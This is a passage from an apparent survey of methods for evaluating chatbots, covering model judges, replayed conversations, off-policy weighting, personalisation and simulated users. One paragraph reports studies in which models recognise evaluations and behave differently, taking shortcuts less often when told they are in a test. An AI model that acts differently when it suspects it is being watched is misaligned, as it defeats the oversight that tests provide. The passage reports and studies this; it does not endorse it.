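Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The judge that accepts everything has $p_o = p_e = 0.9$, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

For grades on a scale, researchers often report the correlation between the judge's grades and people's. Correlation doesn't detect a constant offset, so a judge that always gives two points less than people do still has a correlation of 1. Bland–Altman analysis, which comes from medical research, instead gives the average difference between judge and human grades and the range that contains about 95% of the differences.

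*Judge's Verdict* (2025) shows that the choice of measure affects which model judges look reliable. It compared 54 model judges with human labels on 1,994 items, each labelled by three people. Of the judges, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 also matched the agreement between people, who had an average kappa of 0.80 with one another. GPT-4.5 (kappa 0.81), GPT-4.1 (0.79) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.77) all counted as human-like.

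All these measures treat human ratings as the standard. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) warns that ranking automatic scores by their correlation with averaged human ratings could put them in the wrong order, although nobody had yet shown this happening. It suggests checking whether a score ranks systems as people do, or whether it tracks how a conversation affected the people who had it.

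The last suggestion separates whether an answer is correct from whether it served the person who asked, which a single grade tends to merge. A reply that explains a diagnosis in specialist terms may be entirely accurate but useless to the patient. A judge with a reliable source can check its accuracy, but whether the patient understood it depends on the patient.

### Judging whether an answer is correct

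Ho and colleagues tested judges on short factual answers. They had eight language models answer questions from four reading datasets, then labelled all eight answers to each of 200 sampled questions by hand. They discarded 39 questions because the reference answer was wrong, leaving 1,288 answers. Exact match had a correlation of 0.22 with the human labels. F1 had a correlation of 0.40 when answers scoring above 0.5 were counted as correct. That rule would accept both of the answers about Munich, and raising the threshold to 0.6 would reject only the correct one.

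The three main judges all did better, with average correlations of 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B. They did well on numbers and dates but less well on answers such as job titles, where it is less clear how closely an answer must match to count as correct. The wording of the prompt made little difference, and the judges did not favour their own answers. All of these models are now old, and the best already did far better than word counting.

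The scoring method can change which system scores higher. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need several steps of reasoning, Mistral 7B scored 14.8% on exact match and the larger Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1%. With Qwen as the judge, Mistral scored 75.5% and Mixtral 84.6%.

Ho and colleagues measured this agreement under a favourable condition, using only questions with a sound reference answer. About a fifth of the questions they drew had a faulty reference answer. On those questions, a judge that follows the reference will mark correct answers as wrong.

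Longer answers are harder to score. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tests how well models write the conclusion of a medical meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. Some models worked from the title alone, and others also received summaries of the original studies. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 235B) graded each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one, and the score was the average of their grades. To check the judges, the researchers recruited three pharmacists, two biologists and four people with master's degrees in biohealth, most with about two years' experience. Three of the nine graded each conclusion in the check on the same rubric. The check covered 20 meta-analyses under each of four conditions (two models, each working in two ways).

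The correlation between judges and people ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. On average, people graded 0.1 to 0.3 points higher than the judges. Even in the condition with the narrowest range, the human grade for a single conclusion could fall between 1.2 points below the judges' grade and 1.5 points above it, a wide gap on a five-point scale.

An average over many conclusions is much more reliable than a single grade. If the errors are independent, averaging over the benchmark's 81 meta-analyses reduces a spread of that size to a standard error of less than 0.1 points. The judges and the people also agreed on the main comparison, giving higher grades to conclusions written with the original studies at hand. The judges are therefore better suited to comparing systems than to deciding whether one conclusion is fit for a doctor to read. The check also used only 20 conclusions per condition, so a measured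 correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85.

MedMeta also shows that a similarity score can miss factual errors. In one condition, Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the original studies, and the models wrote fluent but false conclusions. The judges' average grade for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 3.16 to 1.01. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words rather than the exact words, fell only from 0.855 to 0.845. A conclusion that a drug works uses nearly the same vocabulary as a conclusion that it does not.

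One of the three judges, o4-mini, was also among the models fooled by the reversed studies. It had only the false evidence when it wrote conclusions, but as a judge it could compare them with the published conclusion. This suggests that much of the judges' reliability came from having this reference. A judge checking a medical answer against the same faulty evidence might well have approved the answer.

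### Replacing the judge

Companies regularly withdraw old models, and grades may change when a model used as a judge has to be replaced. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, tried to reproduce three tests of chatbots that offer emotional support. For one of them, MentalChat16K, the original judges (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro) were no longer available, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the same responses.

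The new judges gave lower grades on nearly every criterion. Grades dropped most for active listening, empathy and considering a problem from several angles, and changed less for safety and open-mindedness. A chatbot tested in 2026 could therefore look less empathetic than one tested in 2023 only because the judge had changed. By contrast, when the researchers reran another of the tests on the same chatbots with the test's original judge, GPT-4o, the results were nearly identical.

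Sprigler and colleagues also had several judges grade the chatbots on one common set of criteria. For overall quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave DeepSeek-LLaMA 4.4 out of 10 and Llama 3.3 gave it 7.6, yet the two judges largely agreed on which chatbots were strong and which were weak. The choice of judge would therefore matter much more for a rule such as "release the chatbot if it scores above 7" than for choosing between a strong chatbot and a weak one.

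Agreement between judges does not show that they are right. On one of the three tests, every judge ranked human-written replies last for empathy, behind those of three language models. The judges may have been right about the text, since language models readily produce warm and validating phrases. But the study collected no new ratings from people, so it cannot show whether the newer judges' stricter grades were closer to human opinion, or whether people seeking help would have felt better understood by the chatbots.

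### Judging whether an answer served the person

Testing a judge on this second question requires judgments from the people who asked. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) collected them for a system that writes personalised research reports. The system infers a profile of the user's interests from papers they have chosen, suggests ways to tailor the report, and writes it with citations.

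The team first evaluated the system offline with invented users and a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge answered fairly objective questions, such as whether a statement in the profile contradicted the papers it cited, or whether the report had carried out a requested change. For each yes-or-no check, one of the researchers labelled 30 to 50 examples without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researcher and the judge agreed on 82% to 97% of the examples, depending on the check. These figures slightly overstate the judge's reliability because the team rewrote a prompt whenever agreement fell below 70%. The system did well against its rivals on these checks.

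The team then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. All of them already used similar tools, and they brought five papers and three questions of their own. While using the system, they judged the statements in their profiles, the suggested changes and how the reports carried them out. They were satisfied in 73% of their 1,044 judgements.

The other 27% revealed nine common complaints that the offline checks had missed. Some profile statements about all of a user's work applied to only a few papers. Some suggestions were too narrow and would have left out useful material, and some reports were too vague. Users also rejected suggestions because they did not trust the system to carry them out, and dismissed statements in their profile that were true but unimportant.

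Balepur and colleagues next asked whether judges could have predicted these reactions. For each complaint, they matched every output a user disliked with two the same user liked, one chosen at random and one as similar as possible in style. Always guessing "liked" would therefore be right two-thirds of the time. Four language models received the same material as the user, plus a definition of the complaint and six worked examples. None did significantly better than always guessing "liked". Giving them three examples or none did not help, and neither did asking only whether the user would be satisfied.

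The test was deliberately hard, and 21 computer scientists are a narrow group. The team acknowledges that a different prompt or model might succeed. A human stranger might do no better with the same material, in which case the problem is missing information, and a more capable judge would not solve it. The papers a user has chosen show what interests them, but not which facts they already know, how much detail they want today, or whether they trust the system.

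The contrast with the offline checks suggests that a judge can score reliably only what can be decided from the text. A judge can tell whether a report followed an instruction by reading both. Whether the user was glad of the result depends partly on things that appear in neither. For empathy, a judge can assess whether a reply expresses warmth, but only the user can say whether they felt understood.

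Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 conference on language technology. Seventeen used model judges, and ten of those checked how reliable the judges were. Only two of the 31 papers ran a study with real users. Balepur and colleagues suggest training judges on real satisfaction ratings. A small set of human ratings can also be used to correct a judge's average score, but both methods require collecting ratings from users first.

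## Replaying recorded questions and conversations

Researchers can replay recorded conversations instead of collecting ratings from users, but the recorded questions respond to someone else's answers rather than to those of the system being tested. Li and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing four systems both on recorded questions and in live conversations.

### The same systems in replay and in live conversation

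All four systems take the teacher's place in QuAC. They answer with a stretch of text from a Wikipedia section that the student cannot see, or reply that they cannot answer. BERT, the simplest, reads the new question together with the last two exchanges. GraphFlow tracks how the questions, earlier answers and section refer to one another. HAM learns which earlier turns matter for the current question. ExCorD, which had the best published score on QuAC at the time, trains on extra versions of the questions that make sense on their own. These systems are far weaker than today's chat assistants, but the study's design would suit any conversational system.

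The team first replayed the recorded questions $Q_i^*$ in two ways. With gold history, the system saw the teacher's stored answers $A_i^*$:

$$A_i \sim \mathcal{M}(P, Q_1^*, A_1^*, \ldots, Q_{i-1}^*, A_{i-1}^*, Q_i^*)$$

With predicted history, it saw its own earlier answers $A_i$ between the same recorded questions:

$$A_i \sim \mathcal{M}(P, Q_1^*, A_1, \ldots, Q_{i-1}^*, A_{i-1}, Q_i^*)$$

For the live conversations, the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to talk to the systems on 100 of the sections. A worker saw the title, some background and QuAC's own first question, then asked between 8 and 12 questions. Afterwards the worker read the section and marked each answer correct or incorrect. This produced 1,446 conversations, roughly 360 for each system, with 15,059 questions and answers in total.

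Besides accepting dates unchecked, the workers tended to mark "cannot answer" as wrong without checking whether the section contained an answer. The two extra annotators for each conversation therefore read the section first, then saw only the question and decided whether the section answered it. They saw the answer only if they had called the question answerable. The majority of the three verdicts decided each case. Even so, Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) was only 0.60 overall and 0.68 on whether a question had an answer. Many of the questions were short and ambiguous, so the live scores contain some human error too.

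The table gives word-level F1 for the replays and the share of correct answers for the live conversations.

| Evaluation | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, gold history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Replay, predicted history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Replay, predicted history, questions rewritten by a program (F1) | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Replay, predicted history, questions replaced by human rewrites (F1) | 54.2 | 47.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 |
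| Live conversation (accuracy) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

The live figures are much higher partly because F1 penalises correct answers that differ from the stored one. People who talked to the systems also asked more open questions, such as "What else is interesting?", which almost any sentence from the section answers. F1 and accuracy are different measures, so only the ranking of the systems can be compared.

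GraphFlow beat BERT by 1.7 points on gold history, but BERT beat GraphFlow by 1.6 points in live conversation. ExCorD's lead over HAM shrank from 2.3 points on gold history to 0.1 in live conversation. A developer who relied on the gold-history scores would have chosen GraphFlow over BERT and overestimated ExCorD's improvement over HAM.

### Why BERT and GraphFlow changed places

Li and colleagues also report separate results for the two kinds of question, and the reversal looks less simple in these than in the overall scores. The figures below come from the live conversations.

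| | BERT | GraphFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that the section does not answer | 34.6% | 20.6% |
| Accuracy on questions that it does answer | 75.9% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy on questions that it does not answer | 95.2% | 72.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 82.6% | 81.0% |

GraphFlow was about seven points better than BERT at finding answers that exist. BERT replied "cannot answer" to 42% of all questions, compared with 15% for GraphFlow. As a result, BERT was nearly always right when no answer existed, but a quarter of its "cannot answer" replies were wrong.

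BERT's refusals also influenced what people asked. After a refusal, people had no new fact to follow up, so they had to guess at another topic, which the section might not cover. Li and colleagues think this is why people asked BERT so many more unanswerable questions. BERT then scored well on those questions by refusing again.

If both systems had been asked QuAC's original mix of questions, about 20% of which have no answer, BERT's live accuracy would have been about 80% and GraphFlow's 81%, matching the gold-history order. BERT's 1.6-point lead is also less than twice its standard error, which is at least 0.9 points, so chance could account for it. The reversal is evidence that replay and live conversation measure different things, but it does not show that BERT was the more useful system. Live accuracy also rewards a system here for questions that its own unhelpful answers provoked.

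### Recorded questions that stop making sense

Predicted history is only a partial repair, though it removes the reference answers to earlier questions, which no system has in real use. All four systems did worse with it, by 6.5 points for ExCorD and 15.3 for GraphFlow. They did worse partly because they had to cope with their own mistakes, as they would in real use, and partly because they faced questions that no longer fit the conversation, which no real user would ask.

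To see how often the second effect occurs, Li and colleagues read 100 conversations with ExCorD, the best of the four systems. Its answers made 23% of the recorded questions invalid.

The largest group of invalid questions (44%) contained a pronoun or phrase that no longer referred to anything. In one conversation, the student asked for the first song of the band Frenzal Rhomb, and the teacher named "Punch in the Face". ExCorD replied that it could not answer. The next recorded question was "How did it fare?", but the new history did not include the song that "it" referred to.

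Another 39% were incoherent, although a reader with the section could still answer them. In one conversation, a student asked whether the preacher Billy Graham succeeded in becoming a chaplain, and the teacher mentioned that Graham caught mumps. ExCorD instead described a period of recuperation in Florida. The student's next recorded question was whether Graham retired after the mumps diagnosis, but the conversation with ExCorD had not mentioned mumps.

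In the remaining 17%, the question still made sense but its correct answer had changed, as with Wozniak's birthday. In another case, a student asked for other interesting facts about the metal band Testament and then asked what happened after "this change in crew". The teacher had described one musician's return, but ExCorD had described another musician's departure.

About half of the lost references came from acceptable answers. Among the questions with a lost reference, 37% followed a different but correct answer to an open question, and 14% followed an answer that was shorter than the teacher's and left out the detail that the student took up. Another 40% followed a wrong answer, and 10% followed a mistaken "cannot answer". Replay with predicted history penalises a system even when its answers were acceptable, and a broken question can also cause errors at later turns.

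### Repairing the questions

Li and colleagues tried to repair the lost references automatically. Their method uses a coreference program, which works out what each pronoun or phrase in a text refers to:

1. Run the program on the conversation with the stored answers, and note what the new question refers to.
2. Run it again on the conversation with the system's own answers.
3. If the two results share no words, treat the question as invalid.
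4. Replace the pronoun or phrase with the name from the first run, and ask the system the rewritten question.

"How did it fare?" would become a question about "Punch in the Face". Requiring shared words rather than identical names allows for differently worded answers, such as "an elderly Chinese lady and a little boy" and "elderly Chinese lady", after which "she" refers to the same person.

In a manual check of 100 conversations, the method found 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid. Most of the false alarms involved pronouns for the main person in the section. These did little harm, because the system reads the section and can identify that person. The method turned 68% of the correctly flagged questions into correct standalone questions, so about half of all invalid questions (0.72 × 0.68) were both found and rewritten correctly. The rewriting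 errors were mostly grammatical, as when "Did they arrest him for doing this?" became "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?"

The team compared this with questions that people had rewritten to make sense on their own. The human rewrites did slightly worse in most comparisons. They were longer than ordinary QuAC questions and included details that misled the systems. One asked whether the cricketer Mohammad Amir played in other notable matches "besides on 9 November 2009", and the system answered with a tour from later in 2009. The program left the original question unchanged, and the system answered it correctly.

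All three kinds of replay with predicted history ranked the systems in the same order as the live conversations, apart from the tie between HAM and ExCorD. But plain predicted history did so without any rewriting, and rewriting changed no score by more than 1.4 points. The agreement may be partly a coincidence. GraphFlow came last in the replays because, with its own answers in the history, it detected only 33% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 72.5% in the live conversations.

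Li and colleagues also compared each pair of systems section by section, counting how often an automatic score picked the same winner as people did. Scores using gold history matched people's choices least often. Rewriting did best for most pairs, though plain predicted history was better for comparing GraphFlow with HAM or ExCorD. No method reached 70% agreement for any pair, and guessing would be right about half the time.

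Part of this disagreement must come from noise in the human evaluation. People asked each system only about 37 questions per section, so the difference between two systems' accuracies has a standard error of about 8 points, which is more than the gap between the best and the worst system. Even an ideal automatic score would often pick a different winner from the human evaluation on a single section. The results support using predicted history to rank systems over a whole dataset, but not to decide which one handles a particular topic better.

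### Weighting logged conversations

When QuAC is replayed, the recorded questions don't respond to the answers of the system being tested. In logs of real conversations between people and an earlier system, each question responds to the answer the person actually received. If a new system would have given the same answers, the log shows how a conversation with it could have gone. Off-policy evaluation builds on this idea to estimate how well a new system would do in live use, by weighting each conversation in another system's logs.

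Let $\beta$ be the system that produced the logs and $\pi$ the new one. In a conversation of $T$ turns, $h_t$ stands for everything before turn $t$, and the user gives a rating $r$ at the end. The probability of the whole conversation is a product over turns, in which each turn contributes the probability of the user's question and the probability of the system's answer. Dividing its probability under the new system by its probability under the old one gives the importance weight:

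$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathcal{H}(Q_t \mid h_t)\,\pi(A_t \mid h_t, Q_t)}{\mathcal{H}(Q_t \mid h_t)\,\beta(A_t \mid h_t, Q_t)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(A_t \mid h_t, Q_t)}{\beta(A_t \mid h_t, Q_t)}$$

The user's part cancels because, after the same exchange of messages, a user would ask the same next question with the same probability whichever system had written the answers. Nobody needs a model of the user. With $N$ logged conversations, the estimated average rating of the new system is

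$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i r_i$$

The estimate weights each recorded conversation's rating by how likely the new system is to have that conversation, relative to the system that produced the logs. The weight is two if the new system is twice as likely to have the conversation, and zero if it could never have it. Over many sets of logs, the estimate averages out to the rating that the new system would receive from the same kind of users.

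The weights multiply across turns, so long conversations leave few usable logs. Suppose the old system chose between two equally likely replies at every turn, and the new system always gives the same one of the two in a given situation. A logged conversation of ten turns matches the new system throughout with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Each matching log gets a weight of 1,024, and the others get 0. A company with 10,240 logged conversations would have about ten matches. If eight of those ten users were satisfied, the estimate would be 80%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing that error to 4 points would take about 100,000 conversations.

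Less data is wasted when the two systems are more similar. If the new system chooses between the same two replies with probabilities of 60% and 40%, each turn multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. A common approximation of the effective sample size is the number of logs divided by the average squared weight, which here is $1.04^{10}$, or about 1.5. The 10,240 conversations are then equivalent to about 6,900. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the average squared weight is about 141, and the same logs are equivalent to only 73 conversations. The method therefore suits small adjustments to a system and short conversations. Language models can word each reply in an enormous number of ways, so two different models will almost never produce the same ten replies.

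The old system must also have had some chance of giving every reply the new one gives. If the new system asks clarifying questions and the old one never did, the logs contain no user responses to such questions, and weighting the logged data cannot make up for their absence.

### Estimating the weights without the old system's probabilities

Computing the weight requires the probability that the old system gave each logged reply. Evaluators often cannot get these probabilities, especially when the logs come from several systems or from human operators. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, propose a method called ENIGMA that does without them. It estimates a single ratio for each point in a conversation:

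$$\zeta(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far and $a$ is the reply. The numerator is how often the new system would reach that point and give that reply, and the denominator is how often this happens in the logs. The estimated rating of the new system is the average of the logged ratings, weighted by the ratio at the end of each conversation:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_i \zeta_i r_i}{\sum_i \zeta_i}$$

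ENIGMA learns the ratios by using a property that the correct ones must have. Jiang and colleagues first join the conversations into an endless sequence, padding the short ones and starting a new one whenever the last ends. In such a sequence, the long-run average of any quantity is the same at the current step and the next. One neural network looks for a quantity whose average, weighted by the ratios, differs between the two steps, while another adjusts the ratios until no difference remains. At each logged point, the procedure needs only the new system's reply, not the old system's probabilities.

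The problem of multiplying weights remains. Because $s$ contains the whole conversation so far, the exact ratio at the last turn equals the product in the earlier formula if one system produced all the logs. ENIGMA does better because it approximates the ratio with RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. The approximation can use similarities between conversations, so a log may still be informative when its wording differs from what the new system would have written. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well the network recognizes similar conversations.

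Jiang and colleagues tested ENIGMA on 24 systems that sell flight tickets. Twenty people had five conversations with each system, and every conversation received a score between 0 and 1. ENIGMA estimated each system's average score from the logs of the other 23. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the scores from people's conversations with the systems. BLEU had a correlation of about zero, and a method that has the system talk to a simulated customer reached 0.73. Among the systems that performed reasonably well, which are harder to tell apart, the correlation fell to 0.89 for ENIGMA and 0.37 for the simulated customer.

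The researchers then tested ENIGMA on 29 small-talk chatbots trained on the ConvAI2 data, using 2,616 logged conversations. The correlation between its estimates and human ratings averaged 0.97 across ten kinds of rating, such as language quality. The average dropped to 0.73 when ENIGMA had a tenth of the logs, and to 0.65 when the researchers removed the logs of chatbots similar to the one under test.

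The last figure shows how much the method depends on its main assumption, that the logs cover what the new system will do. The ticket sellers had all learned from the same collection of conversations and differed only in how much of it they saw and in their training settings, so logs from 23 of them covered the twenty-fourth's behavior well. Jiang and colleagues could not use the original conversations between human sellers and customers as logs, because human sellers nearly always book the right ticket and so rarely fail in the ways a weak system does. QuAC's recordings have the same gap, because the teacher's answers are usually good. If a company replaces its assistant with a very different model, its logs will cover the new system less well than the researchers' logs did. No estimator can fix that, because the best possible accuracy falls as the ratios grow.

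### The system in the test and the system people use

Replay and off-policy evaluation both assume that the evaluator is testing the same system that people will use. But evaluators usually test a language model with stateless calls, which are requests with no memory of earlier ones, while chat products adapt to each user.

Wang compared the two conditions with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Half of the 800 participants used ChatGPT and half used Gemini. The researchers recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted each of 13 questions into a new chat and copied the response into a survey. The researchers also sent the questions to the same models in stateless calls.

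Nine of the questions asked for five recommendations, on subjects such as restaurants, films and credit cards. One was "What are some companies I might like? Please list five." In stateless calls, Tesla appeared in 93% of the lists and the clothing company Patagonia in 91%. In people's own accounts, Tesla appeared in 35% and Patagonia in 37%. By three measures, the answers to all nine questions were more varied in the accounts.

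Variety is desirable in recommendations, such as a list of companies, because they should depend on who is asking, but it is harder to justify when a question has one correct answer. Two of the 13 questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and two came from a test of everyday moral judgement. For one of the MMLU questions, participants' accounts returned all four answer options, including some that the stateless calls never gave.

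Four benchmark questions are too few to show how much personalisation affects scores on a whole test, and the researchers picked ones whose answers already varied in stateless calls. They estimated the wider effect with a simulation, because running hundreds of questions through real accounts would have cost too much. For each of ten simulated users, the model received either somebody's past conversation with a chatbot or an invented personal description, then answered 514 MMLU questions. Scores varied more between these users than between repeated stateless runs, and all of Gemini's personalised scores were below its lowest stateless score. The spread was comparable to the 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, so personalisation could change the order of the leading models.

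The comparison in real accounts has other weaknesses:

- Of the 1,606 people who began the survey, 50.2% dropped out, many because they did not want to log in or found the chatbot slow. Those who stayed may differ from typical users.
- The survey told ChatGPT users to switch the memory feature on and invited them to fill in their personal instructions. It therefore measured personalised use, and people who leave these features off may see a smaller difference.
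- The researchers asked for links to some of the chats and examined 50 of them. Of the 32 that were usable, four showed earlier messages in the same chat, against the instructions.

The study shows that a chat product and a stateless call give different answers, but it cannot attribute the whole gap to personalisation, because the two can also differ in ways unrelated to the individual user, such as the company's standing instructions to the model. Whatever the cause, a score from stateless calls describes the model in a setting that few ordinary users encounter. Evaluators can narrow the gap by replaying questions with a realistic user history attached. Wang recommends this and asks companies to give researchers access to anonymised user profiles to do it.

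Some recent models also respond to signs that they are in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) in December. In 96% of runs in one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering this sometimes changes what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small, "very tentative" experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% after peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied made the right decision less often in safety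 tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its score if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

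## Simulated users

Unlike a recorded script, a simulated user writes each message after it has received the system's last reply. In the notation used earlier for live conversations, a program $\mathcal{S}$ with a goal $G$ takes the place of the human questioner $\mathcal{H}$:

$$Q_i \sim \mathcal{S}(G, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1})$$

Evaluation with simulated users falls between live sessions with people and tests on a fixed dataset. The conversation is live, as it is with a person, so each system's answers affect the turns it must respond to later. As with a fixed dataset, no person takes part, so researchers can run thousands of conversations cheaply and repeat them for every new version of a system. But the results carry over to people only to the extent that the simulator $\mathcal{S}$ behaves like the human user $\mathcal{H}$.

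### From rules to language models

Early simulated users ran on hand-written rules. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well*, used one to test 16 systems that help people find restaurants, trains and tourist attractions. Each conversation starts from a goal with two parts. The constraints might be a Japanese restaurant in the city centre, and the information to find out might be its address and phone number. The researchers drew the details of 1,000 goals from MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 conversations on such topics. At each turn, the simulator works in three steps:

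1. A language-understanding model turns the system's reply into a structured form, such as "offers a restaurant" or "asks for the price range".
2. Hand-written rules update a stack of things that the simulated user still has to mention or ask, and choose what comes next. If the system reports that nothing fits, the rules can change a constraint.
3. A third component picks a sentence from the collection that expresses the chosen items.

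The system has 20 turns to finish the task. A program counts it as a success only if the system supplied all the requested information and offered something that met every constraint.

A language model can replace all three steps. The researcher describes the goal in ordinary language and tells the model to play the customer. This takes less work for each new task and produces more varied wording. However, the researcher can no longer learn how the simulated user will behave by reading its rules, and has to run it to find out.

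### Comparing the corpus, the simulator and people

Takanobu and colleagues compared results from testing components separately on MultiWOZ, running whole systems with the simulator, and having people talk to five of the systems.

The corpus tests poorly predicted how whole systems performed. TRADE, a component that tracks what the user wants, was right on 48.6% of turns, and SUMBT, which does the same job, was right on 46.7%. But in otherwise identical systems, the one with SUMBT completed 27.8% of the simulated tasks and the one with TRADE completed 22.4%. The mismatch was larger for the component that words the replies. A neural network scored 51.6 on BLEU and a program that copies sentences from the corpus scored 33.1, but the system using the network succeeded on 43.0% of tasks and the one using the copying program succeeded on 80.9%. Corpus tests give each component correct input, so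 they don't measure how it handles the other components' mistakes in a conversation.

For the comparison with people, 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk talked to each of the five systems and judged whether it had completed the task.

| System | Success with simulator (%) | Success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate components, with hand-written rules | 80.9 | 62 |
| DAMD, a single model for the whole job | 48.5 | 23 |
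| LaRL, a model that chooses and words replies | 47.7 | 23 |
| LaRL with SUMBT | 40.4 | 14 |
| SUMBT with hand-written rules | 27.8 | 27 |

The clearly best system also scored highest with the simulator, but the simulator overestimated most systems, three of them by a factor of two or more. DAMD had succeeded on 60.4% of single turns in the corpus, so its score fell at each step closer to real users.

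Takanobu and colleagues report correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 between simulated and human results for each system, and conclude that simulation is a valid substitute in early development. The table supports a narrower conclusion. The two success rates have a correlation of 0.84 across the five systems, but about −0.3 when the winner is excluded. The system that came last with the simulator came second with people. Its four-point lead over DAMD with people could be chance, since the human results allow for DAMD being anywhere from 16 points behind to 8 points ahead, but DAMD's 21-point lead in simulation is well outside that range.

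Takanobu and colleagues attribute the overestimates to the simulator drawing its sentences from the same conversations used to train the systems, which means the systems are tested on wording similar to their training data. Real users phrase things differently and do things the simulator does not, such as checking whether the system has booked seven seats.

### Giving a task piece by piece

Simulation can also test what happens when a user doesn't state everything at once. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. The tests covered programming, database queries, commands to other software, school mathematics, table captions and summaries. One mathematics problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the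 user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It held all the pieces, chose the one that best fitted the conversation so far, and reworded it without changing its content. It revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the system gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The researchers compared three conditions:

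- **Full:** the system receives the original instruction in one message.
- **Concatenated:** the system receives all the pieces in one message, as a list.
- **Split:** the system receives the pieces one at a time.

The rewording alone made the task only slightly harder, since scores in the concatenated condition averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions. In the split condition, the 15 models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average than with the full instruction. The best runs got only slightly worse, but scores varied much more. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and found that the gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then kept building on it.

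More than 200,000 of these conversations cost about $5,000, or roughly 2.5 cents each. The researchers read several hundred of them and found errors by the simulator or the scoring programs in fewer than 5%. The errors hurt the system in fewer than 2% of the conversations, which is far too few to explain the drop.

The design also gives the models an advantage in the split condition, because they can answer several times and need only one correct answer. On the other hand, real users may state more than one detail per message. Laban and colleagues therefore present the simulation as a way of studying the models and do not claim that the conversations are typical. They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 31 instructions divided into two to eight pieces, and both models became unreliable with only two pieces.

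### Results on newer models

Laban later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

The drop is smaller for factual questions, and it has a different cause. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, 2026) applied the same design to 750 questions that need several facts to answer. Ten models answered them using seven search methods, which fetch documents before each reply. The word-overlap score fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7%, when the search used all of the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model, lost 5.4 points, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7.

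Handa and Azad also tested a concatenated condition, which puts all the clues in one message. Rewording the question into conversational clues lowered scores by about 5.8 points on average across the seven search methods, and spreading the clues over several messages raised them by about 0.6. The clues sound like a user describing something in passing, such as "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", and search methods that match words did worst with them. Spreading the clues out helped partly because the system searched again after each message and partly because the researchers counted the best answer in the conversation. Without any search, the models lost 4.0 points, 2.5 of them from the rewording. If the researchers had compared only the original question with the conversation, the whole loss would have seemed to come from the conversation.

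Simulated users can also change their requests during a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), accuracy was up to roughly 30% lower with such users than with a single message, and the largest drops were in web search and software repair. On the software repair tasks, several systems, including GPT-5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls.

### Comparing 31 simulators with 451 people

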